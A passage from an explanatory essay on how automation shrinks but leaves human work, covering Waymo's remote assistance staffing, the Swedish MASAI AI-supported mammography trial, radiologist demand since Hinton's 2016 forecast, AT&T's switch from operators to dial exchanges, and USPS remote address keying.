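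The fleet is also growing. Waymo had 4,488 cars at the time of the November recall, so it would have needed about 105 agents on duty to keep February's ratio. *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) describes a reported plan that would raise that to about 470 agents. That should be enough on an ordinary day, and large pools need proportionally fewer spare staff than small ones. But a blackout like San Francisco's could stop several times as many cars in one city, and agents in Arizona or the Philippines can't physically push a stopped car out of an ambulance's way.

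## Breast screening: a trial in which AI cut the reading workload

A mammogram (an X-ray of the breast) can wait until a radiologist has time to read it, so a screening programme doesn't need people on standby the way a taxi fleet does. The time goes into checking. Most organised programmes in Europe use double reading, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, usually without knowing what the other decided.

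In Norway, if either radiologist sees anything suspicious, the case goes to a consensus meeting, which decides whether to recall the woman for more tests. *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* (Hovda, Holen and Hofvind, 2026) gives the rates for 2024. For every 1,000 women screened, radiologists made 2,000 readings, discussed 72 cases, recalled 32 women and found about six cancers. The second reading catches some cancers that the first reader misses, but it nearly always confirms that the woman is healthy. Breast radiologists are in short supply across Europe.

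### How the trial sorted the images

The Swedish trial MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested whether software could pick out the images that need a second reading. It ran at four sites from April 2021 to December 2022. A computer randomly divided 105,934 women into two groups after their mammograms (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*). In one group, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI. In the other, software called Transpara first gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10.

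| Risk score | Readers | Help from the software |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 (low) | One radiologist | The score |
| 8 to 9 (intermediate) | One radiologist | The score, and marks on suspicious areas |
| 10 (high) | Two radiologists | The score, and marks on suspicious areas |

Radiologists could see the score from the start but were told to read the image themselves before turning on the marks. For roughly the riskiest 1 percent of images, they were also told to recall the woman unless the software was obviously wrong.

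The women did not know which group they were in, but the 16 radiologists did. The radiologists rolled a die before each session to decide which group's images to read. This prevented those who liked the software from choosing to work with it.

### Which readings disappeared

Radiologists made 61,248 readings in the AI group, 44 percent fewer than the 109,692 in the other group. The table's reconstruction matches those totals almost exactly if each consensus meeting, where two radiologists look at the case again, counts as two readings.

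| Readings | Standard group (52,872 women) | AI group (53,043 women) |
|---|---|---|
| First readings | 52,872 | 53,043 |
| Second readings | 52,872 | 4,168 |
| Consensus meetings, at two readings each | 3,916 | 4,046 |
| Reconstructed total | 109,660 | 61,257 |
| Published total | 109,692 | 61,248 |

The AI group still had 3,800 second readings for high-risk images and 368 for images that the software failed to score, which went through the standard procedure. Using AI eliminated the other 92 percent of second readings but none of the first readings.

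A person still looked at every woman's images, so the straight-through rate was zero. MASAI's software finished no cases but removed 44 percent of the readings, while Klarna's chatbot handled two thirds of chats and saved about 23 percent of the labour, by the company's own figures. The 44 percent was close to the limit for this design, because dropping all the second readings would have saved only 48 percent with one radiologist still reading every mammogram.

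### Cancers found and cancers missed

Screening found 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the standard group, or 29 percent more per woman screened with AI. The groups had nearly the same number of false alarms (772 and 765), in which a recalled woman turned out not to have cancer.

The trial's main measure was the number of interval cancers, meaning cancers diagnosed after a clear screening and before the next one is due. Fewer readings might have let such cancers through. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the standard group. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives the counts as 82 and 93 women.

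The researchers had decided in advance that AI would pass if they could rule out a 20 percent increase in interval cancers. The confidence interval ran from 35 percent fewer to 18 percent more, so AI passed narrowly. The result doesn't establish that AI reduces interval cancers, since the difference could easily be due to chance. Of all cancers, counting both those found at screening and interval cancers, screening found 80.5 percent in the AI group and 73.8 percent in the standard group.

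Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer appeared between screenings. Most of the additional cancers would therefore probably have been found at a later screening, or never. Finding a cancer earlier can spare a woman harsher treatment, but if it would never otherwise have been found, she is treated needlessly. Needless treatment is less of a concern here because Hernström and colleagues saw no increase in the least aggressive form of ductal carcinoma in situ, an early cancer confined to the milk ducts.

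### From readings to hours

The number of readings is a crude measure of work, because a ten-second glance counts as much as a long examination. But reading time is hard to record accurately. In the Norwegian data, the recorded time for a single reading ranged from zero seconds to 4 hours and 47 minutes, presumably because some radiologists were interrupted or forgot to log out.

The readings that MASAI removed were probably the quick ones. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) found in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* that radiologists in Germany using a different AI system spent an average of 39 seconds on mammograms the software had labelled normal and 67 seconds on the others.

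Suppose that in Sweden 93 of every 100 mammograms take 39 seconds to read and the other seven, which are high-risk, take 67 seconds. MASAI's method then saves 46.5 percent of readings and 44 percent of reading time, not counting consensus meetings. If the high-risk images took five times as long as the others, it would still save 36 percent of reading time. Harder images reduce the saving only a little because two radiologists also read them under the old system.

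AI could also change how long each reading takes, but the evidence on this conflicts. In a Swedish experiment, *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, AI support cut the average time for double reading from 21 seconds to 13. An earlier study that it cites found an increase from 63 seconds to 72. The same proportional increase would reduce MASAI's saving from 44 percent to about 36.

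Consensus meetings and recalls take far longer than readings, and the AI group had slightly more of both. Hovda and colleagues allow one minute for a reading, five minutes for two or three radiologists to discuss a consensus case, and an hour for a recall. The table applies these deliberately generous times to the MASAI figures.

| Radiologists' work | Standard group | AI group |
|---|---|---|
| First and second readings | 1,762 hours | 954 hours |
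| Consensus meetings | 408 hours | 421 hours |
| Recalls | 1,027 hours | 1,110 hours |
| Total | 3,197 hours | 2,485 hours |

On these assumptions, AI saves 22 percent of the time radiologists spend on screening, half the percentage by which it cuts readings. The additional recalls use up 83 of the hours saved, but they were worth making because nearly all of the increase was women with cancer. The AI group had 83 more recalls and only seven more false alarms.

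The saving is smaller still as a share of breast radiologists' total work. Norway's breast centres had the equivalent of 70.7 full-time radiologists in 2024, and reading screening mammograms took up 6.5 of those positions, or 9 percent. Replacing one of the two readers with AI would save about 3.3 positions, or 4.5 percent of the total.

More recalls could easily cancel this saving. Hovda and colleagues calculate that if the recall rate rose from 3.2 to 5.5 percent, the additional tests would require 4.6 more positions. The saving would disappear at a recall rate of about 4.9 percent. In MASAI, the rate rose much less, from 1.9 to 2.1 percent of women. These figures exclude upkeep, such as testing the software locally and monitoring its quality, some of which radiologists do.

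### Why this design saved work

MASAI removed one of the two existing readings of low-risk images. One radiologist would have read those images anyway, so checking the software's judgement added no reading. The clerks in the example office, by contrast, have to reread applications that their software has finished, which is new work. A clinic where only one radiologist reads each image has no second reading to remove, so it could not reduce its workload this way.

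Adding AI to the same double reading can instead increase the workload. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes an earlier study, ScreenTrustCAD, that tested AI as a third reader after two radiologists. A high enough AI score sent a case to the consensus meeting even if neither radiologist had seen a problem. This may find more cancers, but it removes no readings and gives the consensus meeting more cases.

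In MASAI, the AI also sorted the images before anyone opened them, so radiologists did not have to spend time deciding which ones needed a second opinion. The second reader did not inherit a half-finished job, whereas a human agent who takes over from a chatbot may.

Sorting could also remove first readings. Eisemann and colleagues calculated what would have happened in Germany if nobody had read the mammograms that the software labelled normal. These made up 59 percent of the mammograms in their AI group but, at the measured times, only 46 percent of the reading time. Readers would still have had 41 percent of the cases (the case share) and 54 percent of the reading time (the labour share), because the remaining cases took longer than average to read.

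Radiologists in that study sent 8,032 of the "normal" cases to consensus meetings and recalled 1,905 of the women. They found 20 cancers among those recalled, out of 1,679 in the whole AI group. If radiologists had not read the "normal" cases, the programme would have missed those 20 cancers at that screening but spared nearly 1,900 healthy women a recall. By this calculation, it would still have found about 17 percent more cancers than screening without AI. But Hovda and colleagues think European guidelines and the EU's AI Act currently allow a programme to replace only one of the two readers.

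Lund University reports that many Swedish regions have already started to use AI in screening. In November 2026 England announced a £10 million trial that will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

### How radiologists use the software's advice

MASAI's results also depended on radiologists using the score sensibly, which they don't always do. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Agarwal and colleagues gave radiologists an AI's predictions for chest X-rays and found that this did not make them more accurate on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight relative to their own judgement, and treated the two as independent evidence although both came partly from the same image. The researchers concluded that it would usually be better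 to give a case to either the AI or a radiologist than to have them share it.

The Swedish experiment on reading times suggests the opposite problem. With AI support, radiologists flagged fewer healthy women but also missed more cancers, lowering their sensitivity by 7 percent. The images included far more cancers than normal screening does, so the size of the effect may be different in practice.

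MASAI's designers tried to use this tendency by letting radiologists know the risk score, so that they would be slower to recall women with low scores and more careful with those who had high scores. But the radiologists recalled only 39 percent of the women in the highest-risk group, despite their instructions. In Germany, the software showed an alert when a radiologist was about to dismiss a mammogram it considered highly suspicious. Radiologists accepted about half of these alerts, which led them to find 204 of the 1,679 cancers detected in the AI group.

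### Hinton's forecast and the demand for radiologists

In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it "completely obvious" that deep learning, the technique behind modern AI, would do better than radiologists within five years. According to The New Republic, he then added, "It might be 10 years".

Ten years later, the United States has about 10 percent more active radiologists, according to an economist quoted by Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*. One survey put their average pay at $571,000 in 2025, up 9 percent in a year. Gans, who was in the audience for Hinton's remark, cites a lower estimate of $520,000, which is still more than 48 percent above the 2015 figure. Hospitals and clinics had 7,469 open advertisements for radiologists in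 May 2026.

The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed* reports that Hinton has since said his forecast focused too narrowly on image analysis and got the speed wrong. Gans separates Hinton's prediction about the task from his advice about training. MASAI gives the prediction some support, since one radiologist with AI did at least as well as two without it on most mammograms. The advice failed partly because radiologists spend only about a third of their time on diagnosis, according to an estimate Gans quotes. They also supervise scans, discuss results with other doctors and teach.

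Radiologists' caseloads also rose by 25 percent between 2018 and early 2025, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. Suppose AI cut the time for all diagnosis by 44 percent, as it cut readings in MASAI. If diagnosis is a third of the job, the total work per scan would fall by about 15 percent. With 25 percent more scans, radiologists would still need to work 7 percent more hours than before.

Gans sees how well radiologists are doing as encouraging for other jobs that seem exposed to AI. But radiologists have a protection that many workers lack. The public insurance programmes Medicare and Medicaid pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading. American hospitals therefore have a financial reason to have a radiologist read every such scan, even if software can read it just as well.

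## Telephone exchanges and mail sorting: what happened to the remainder over decades

Hinton's forecast is only ten years old, too recent to show whether the work that machines leave to people eventually disappears. Telephone exchanges and mail sorting have longer records. AT&T, which ran most of the US telephone network, began replacing its switchboard operators with machines in 1919 and finished in 1978. The US Postal Service has paid people since 1994 to type in addresses that its machines can't read. Most of the jobs in both cases are gone, but that took decades, and the number of telephone operators rose for about thirty years before falling.

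### What operators did and what the dial replaced

Early callers picked up the telephone and told an operator whom they wanted to reach. The operator worked at an exchange, the building where a district's telephone lines met, and connected the two lines by plugging a wire into a switchboard. In a large city, a call usually took two operators. An "A" operator took the request, and a "B" operator rang the other line and completed the connection. At busy times an A operator might handle 200 to 300 calls an hour, and a B operator 800 to 1,000.

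A operators also timed calls and wrote the tickets for customers' bills. Other operators handled long-distance calls, looked up numbers or sorted out calls that had gone wrong. According to *Goodbye, Operator* (Price, 2019), operators in the early decades also took messages, made wake-up calls and summoned the police or a doctor.

Almon Strowger invented a machine for the main part of this work in 1889. When a caller turned the dial, the telephone sent electrical pulses to the exchange. The pulses moved a series of switches until they reached the right line, so a local call needed neither an A nor a B operator. The machine couldn't look up numbers or handle emergencies, and operators still connected long-distance calls for decades.

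In 1917 AT&T's engineers expected machines to cut the number of operators in large cities by 70 to 80 percent. *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021) estimates the actual effect in cities of up to 100,000 people by comparing those that switched to dial before 1940 with those that did not, using the same difference-in-differences method as the Indiana welfare study. The paper describes the reduction as nearly 50 percent, but its estimate is on a logarithmic scale and converts to about 36 percent. This doesn't prove the engineers wrong, because they were forecasting for larger cities. Still, nearly two thirds of the operators remained after customers began dialling their own local calls.

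The telephone companies' total staff in these cities fell by less, about 23 percent on the same conversion. The companies hired more clerks, mechanics and electrical engineers, some of whom maintained the new equipment or took over tasks that operators used to do.

The remaining operators were also about a year and a half older on average. Feigenbaum and Gross see this as a sign that the remaining calls were more complex and required more experience. That is plausible for long-distance calls, but a company that stops hiring beginners will have older staff even if the work is no harder.

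### Why the change took 59 years

The local Bell System companies that AT&T owned had 32 percent of their telephones on dial by 1930 and 60 percent by 1940. The last manual exchange, on Santa Catalina Island in California, changed over in June 1978. The change was also slow in other countries, lasting from 1912 to 1976 in Britain and from 1912 to 1991 in Australia.

Switching an exchange from the old equipment to the new took a few minutes, but preparing for it took two to three years. Much of the business had developed around the operator.

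- Callers asked for an exchange by name, followed by a four-digit number, and a dial can't send a name. AT&T solved this by printing letters beside the digits, so that callers could dial the first letters of the exchange's name.
- Every customer needed a telephone with a dial, a new directory and some instruction in how to use them.
- The company needed another way to time calls and prepare bills, and special switchboards to connect dial exchanges with manual ones.
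- State regulators had to approve any change in telephone rates.

Feigenbaum and Gross model how such connections can delay automation. Suppose billing costs 80 cents per customer when people do both the billing and the switching. Automating the switching saves 15 cents, but the two activities no longer fit together, which adds 20 cents and raises the cost to 85 cents. Automating the billing as well saves another 15 cents and removes the 20 cents of mismatch, so the cost falls to 50 cents. With these invented figures, the company loses money by automating the switching alone, even if the machines are free. It gains only if it changes both, and it may also have to change numbering, directories and everything else that depends on switching.

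The model explains AT&T's late start better than its late finish, because by the 1920s the company had solved most of these problems and could repeat the solution in city after city. The later delay came mainly from small exchanges. By 1940, 98 percent of the 50 largest cities in the study had at least some dial service, compared with 79 percent of the next 50, 31 percent of those ranked 101 to 500, and 7 percent of the rest.

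Large cities had more to gain from automation because manual switching became more complicated as the network grew. More of a city's calls had to pass through two or three operators, who also had to learn more exchange names. A city with 45,000 subscribers has more than a billion possible pairs of callers, while a town with 500 has about 125,000, though these figures exaggerate the difference in labour because operators connect only the calls that people make. Small towns gained much less from replacing their few operators, and in 1940 over 40 percent of Americans lived in rural areas.

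The first automatic exchanges had also been in small towns. Small companies that competed with AT&T installed them around 1900, partly because they removed the need to pay an operator to wait for calls at night, which a town with few calls could hardly afford.

Historians and economists disagree about why AT&T finally began to automate. Price mainly credits the rise in wages during and after the First World War. Feigenbaum and Gross emphasise the growing complexity of the network, and find that cities where more young women had jobs did not automate sooner. Comparing cities can help explain which ones automated first, but it can't rule out a national rise in wages as the reason AT&T started when it did, because such a rise would have affected every city.

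### More calls, and for a long time more operators

Dial service spread while Americans were making many more calls. Feigenbaum and Gross give figures for the whole telephone industry, where most of the women employed were operators.

| Year | Calls | Women employed per million calls | Women employed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1917 | 21.8 billion | 7.8 | 171,000 |
| 1922 | 24.6 billion | 8.4 | 208,000 |
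| 1927 | 31.6 billion | 7.7 | 243,000 |
| 1932 | 30.0 billion | 6.8 | 205,000 |
| 1937 | 33.6 billion | 6.1 | 203,000 |

Between 1922 and 1937, the number of women employed per million calls fell by 28 percent, but the number of calls rose by 36 percent, so the telephone industry employed only 2 percent fewer women. At the 1922 rate, it would have needed about 283,000 women in 1937, or 80,000 more than it had.

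The dial probably accounts for much of that difference, but perhaps not all of it, because the industry's total staff per million calls had already fallen by 23 percent between 1902 and 1917, before AT&T opened its first dial exchange. Companies were evidently finding other ways to handle calls with fewer people.

Over a longer period, Price reports about 178,000 operators in 1920, 342,000 around mid-century, fewer than 250,000 in 1960, 40,000 in 1984 and 1,460 in 2019. These counts may not all cover the same workers. Feigenbaum and Gross find only 135,000 operators in the telephone industry in 1920, and Price's last figure leaves out switchboards in places such as hotels and hospitals. The differences are too small to change the overall pattern of a long rise followed by a near-complete disappearance.

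The growth in calls probably had causes other than automation, whereas Amodei expects automation itself to create the extra demand. Telephone companies often raised their rates when they introduced the dial, citing the cost of the equipment. The number of calls had also more than quadrupled between 1902 and 1917, while AT&T still connected them by hand. But the dial did allow the network to keep growing, since AT&T had worried about running out of young women to hire as operators.

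Operators also kept their jobs because the early machines handled only local calls. In 1964 the economist Elizabeth Faulkner Baker thought the decline in operator jobs might be nearly over. She expected no machine "in the foreseeable future" to handle the remaining variety of calls, such as credit card calls, conference calls and requests for numbers. The Bell System opened its first permanent electronic exchange the next year, and within two decades most of the remaining operator jobs had disappeared.

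Some of the operators' work passed to customers, who now had to dial. Bell's managers had raised this objection when they decided to keep manual switching. At ten seconds per call, dialling all the calls of 1937 would have taken 93 million hours, a year's work for 47,000 full-time employees. But callers had previously spent time waiting for an operator and saying the number, so the added work for them was much smaller. Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, estimate that dial service saved businesses time overall, though less than an hour and a half per telephone a year.

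### The women who lost the jobs and those who never got them

The same study traced about 27,000 individual operators over ten years. Women are hard to follow from one census to the next because they usually changed their surname when they married, so the economists used family trees that genealogists had put together online. The economists compared operators in cities that changed to dial with operators elsewhere, and with other working women of similar age and background in the same neighbourhoods.

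After a city changed over, its operators were about 8 percentage points less likely to still be telephone operators at the next census. Those over 25 were about 7 points less likely to have any job. Operators of all ages who kept working were about 10 points more likely to have moved to a lower-paying occupation.

Companies could have avoided many of these losses by not replacing operators who left. Turnover was up to 40 percent a year, according to AT&T's internal memos, and at that rate an exchange could have cut its operators by 36 percent in about a year. The older women who had made a career of the job, and had the most to lose, were less likely to leave by choice.

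Girls who grew up after the change did better. The number of young women working as operators fell by 50 to 80 percent, but the share of young women with jobs hardly changed. Among those who worked, the share employed as operators fell by 1.5 percentage points, while the share in secretarial work rose by about 0.5 points and the share in restaurants rose by about 0.8. Much of the secretarial growth was in local industries that hadn't employed secretaries before.

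That is fairly good evidence that young women found other work, but the estimate has a margin of error of about 0.8 percentage points. The lost operator jobs had employed about 0.7 percent of all young women, so their employment could have fallen by that much, though this is unlikely. In the cities hit hardest early in the Great Depression, young women's employment did fall after the change to dial. The economists also found no general fall in wages, though they could not rule out a change of 10 percent either way.

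### Addresses that the machines could not read

A mail-sorting machine takes a picture of each address, and software tries to read it. If the software succeeds, the machine prints a barcode on the envelope, which other machines can use to sort it. Otherwise, the picture goes to a Remote Encoding Center, where a worker called a keyer views it on a screen and types in what is missing. USPS's *Postal Operations* explains that keyers often see what the software has read, so they need only a few keystrokes. The result goes back electronically to the sorting plant, where a machine prints the barcode and the letter rejoins the automated mail.

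The Postal Service opened the first centre in Salt Lake City in 1994 and expected it to operate for ten years. Within three years there were 55 centres, and their staff processed 19 billion images in 1997, according to The Salt Lake Tribune (2016). At one time there were about 32,000 keyers, according to The Postal Record (2022), the letter carriers' union magazine. The Postal Service then closed centres as its machines improved, until only the one in Salt Lake City remained in 2014.

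USPS's *The Postal Service's digital detectives are marking a milestone* describes the centre in April 2024, when it turned thirty. Machines could then read about 99 percent of addresses, up from fewer than half in the 1990s. More than 730 people worked at the centre, which received about 2.3 million images a day.

| Date | Images a year | Staff | Images per employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 1990s | 19 billion | 32,000 | 0.6 million |
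| Undated, probably between 2015 and 2024 | 1.5 billion | 1,070 | 1.4 million |
| 2024 | 0.84 billion | 730 | 1.15 million |

The first row is based on the assumption that staff numbers peaked at about the same time as the 19 billion images. The second row comes from a keyer's account published by USPS. Images fell by 96 percent between the first and last rows, and staff by 98 percent. Unlike the clerks' exceptions in the example office, the remaining images therefore did not take up a growing share of the old labour. Each employee handled about twice as many images in 2024 as in the late 1990s, perhaps because the software supplied more of each address.

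Output per employee seems to have fallen by about 18 percent between the second and third rows. This could be due to harder images, since Salt Lake City took over difficult jobs such as change-of-address mail when other centres closed, or to more part-time work or more time spent waiting. At the keyer's reported rate of 900 images an hour, the 2024 workload takes about 930,000 hours a year. If each of the 730 employees works 1,800 hours a year, keying takes up about 70 percent of their time, which leaves the rest for breaks, supervision and standby.

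### Better machines or fewer letters

The Postal Service attributes the closing of the centres to better reading machines and a big decline in handwritten letters. Both affect the number of images, which equals the number of addresses multiplied by the share that machines can't read.

If that share fell from just over half to 1 percent, the number of images should have fallen about fiftyfold, but it fell about 23-fold, from 52 million a day to 2.3 million. Taken literally, these figures mean that the machines handled more than twice as many addresses in 2024 as in 1997. The Postal Service may have put more kinds of mail through them, or the reading rate of "fewer than half" may come from earlier in the decade or cover only some of the mail. The published figures are too rough to show exactly how much each cause contributed.

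Better reading still seems to be the larger cause over the whole period. The Postal Service attributed its five closures in 2002 to improved reading rates. Even with twice as many images and twice the staff in 2024, the centre would have employed fewer than 1,500 people, about 5 percent of the peak.

The recent decline in staff is harder to explain. According to USPS's *Digital detectives* (2015), the centre had more than 1,500 employees and the machines sorted 99 percent of letters. Nine years later the reading rate was still about 99 percent, but the staff had halved. Falling mail volume may account for much of the decline. Rounding could also hide a large improvement, because a rise from 98.6 to 99.3 percent would halve the share of unread addresses, though both figures round to 99.

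The reading rate also rises when fewer letters are handwritten, even if the software does not improve. Suppose machines fail on 10 percent of handwritten addresses and 0.5 percent of printed ones. If handwritten mail falls from 20 to 5 percent of the total, the overall reading rate rises from 97.6 to 99 percent, and unread addresses fall by more than half. Rates also vary with the mail being counted. Postal Times' *When the USPS can’t decipher bad handwriting* reports that at Utah's distribution centre, a person had to look at the address on about 75,000 of three million pieces a day, or 2.5 percent, which is well above the national figure.

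### Setting one envelope aside

Every small improvement in the Postal Service's software could save labour because one unreadable envelope didn't affect the others. If the reading rate rose from 98 to 99 percent, keyers had half as many images to read the next day, and nobody needed a new address or letterbox. Since the keyers worked from pictures, a centre could also close and send its work to another state, much as one pool of remote assistants can serve taxis in several cities.

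AT&T could not save labour in such small steps. A machine that could connect most local calls was of little use to an exchange until customers had dials and numbers they could dial. In smaller cities, everyone usually changed over at once. Operators still handled difficult calls in places that had changed over and every call in places that had not. Better machines reduced the number of difficult calls, but the other work shrank only when it became worthwhile to rebuild another exchange.

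The two automations differed less at the start. The Postal Service also had to build a system of cameras, barcode sorters and encoding centres before its software could save much work. But it could then improve the software without rebuilding the rest, while AT&T had to repeat much of the rebuilding in each new town.

Baker expected telephone operators to keep their remaining work, but they lost nearly all of it. By contrast, the Postal Service expected its first centre to last ten years, and it is still open after more than thirty because 1 percent of the country's mail is still millions of addresses. If machines could read 99.9 percent of addresses, and mail volume and keying speed stayed the same, the centre would receive 230,000 images a day and need about 73 people. Staffing could not keep falling in proportion to the work forever, because someone would still have to be on duty day and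 night.
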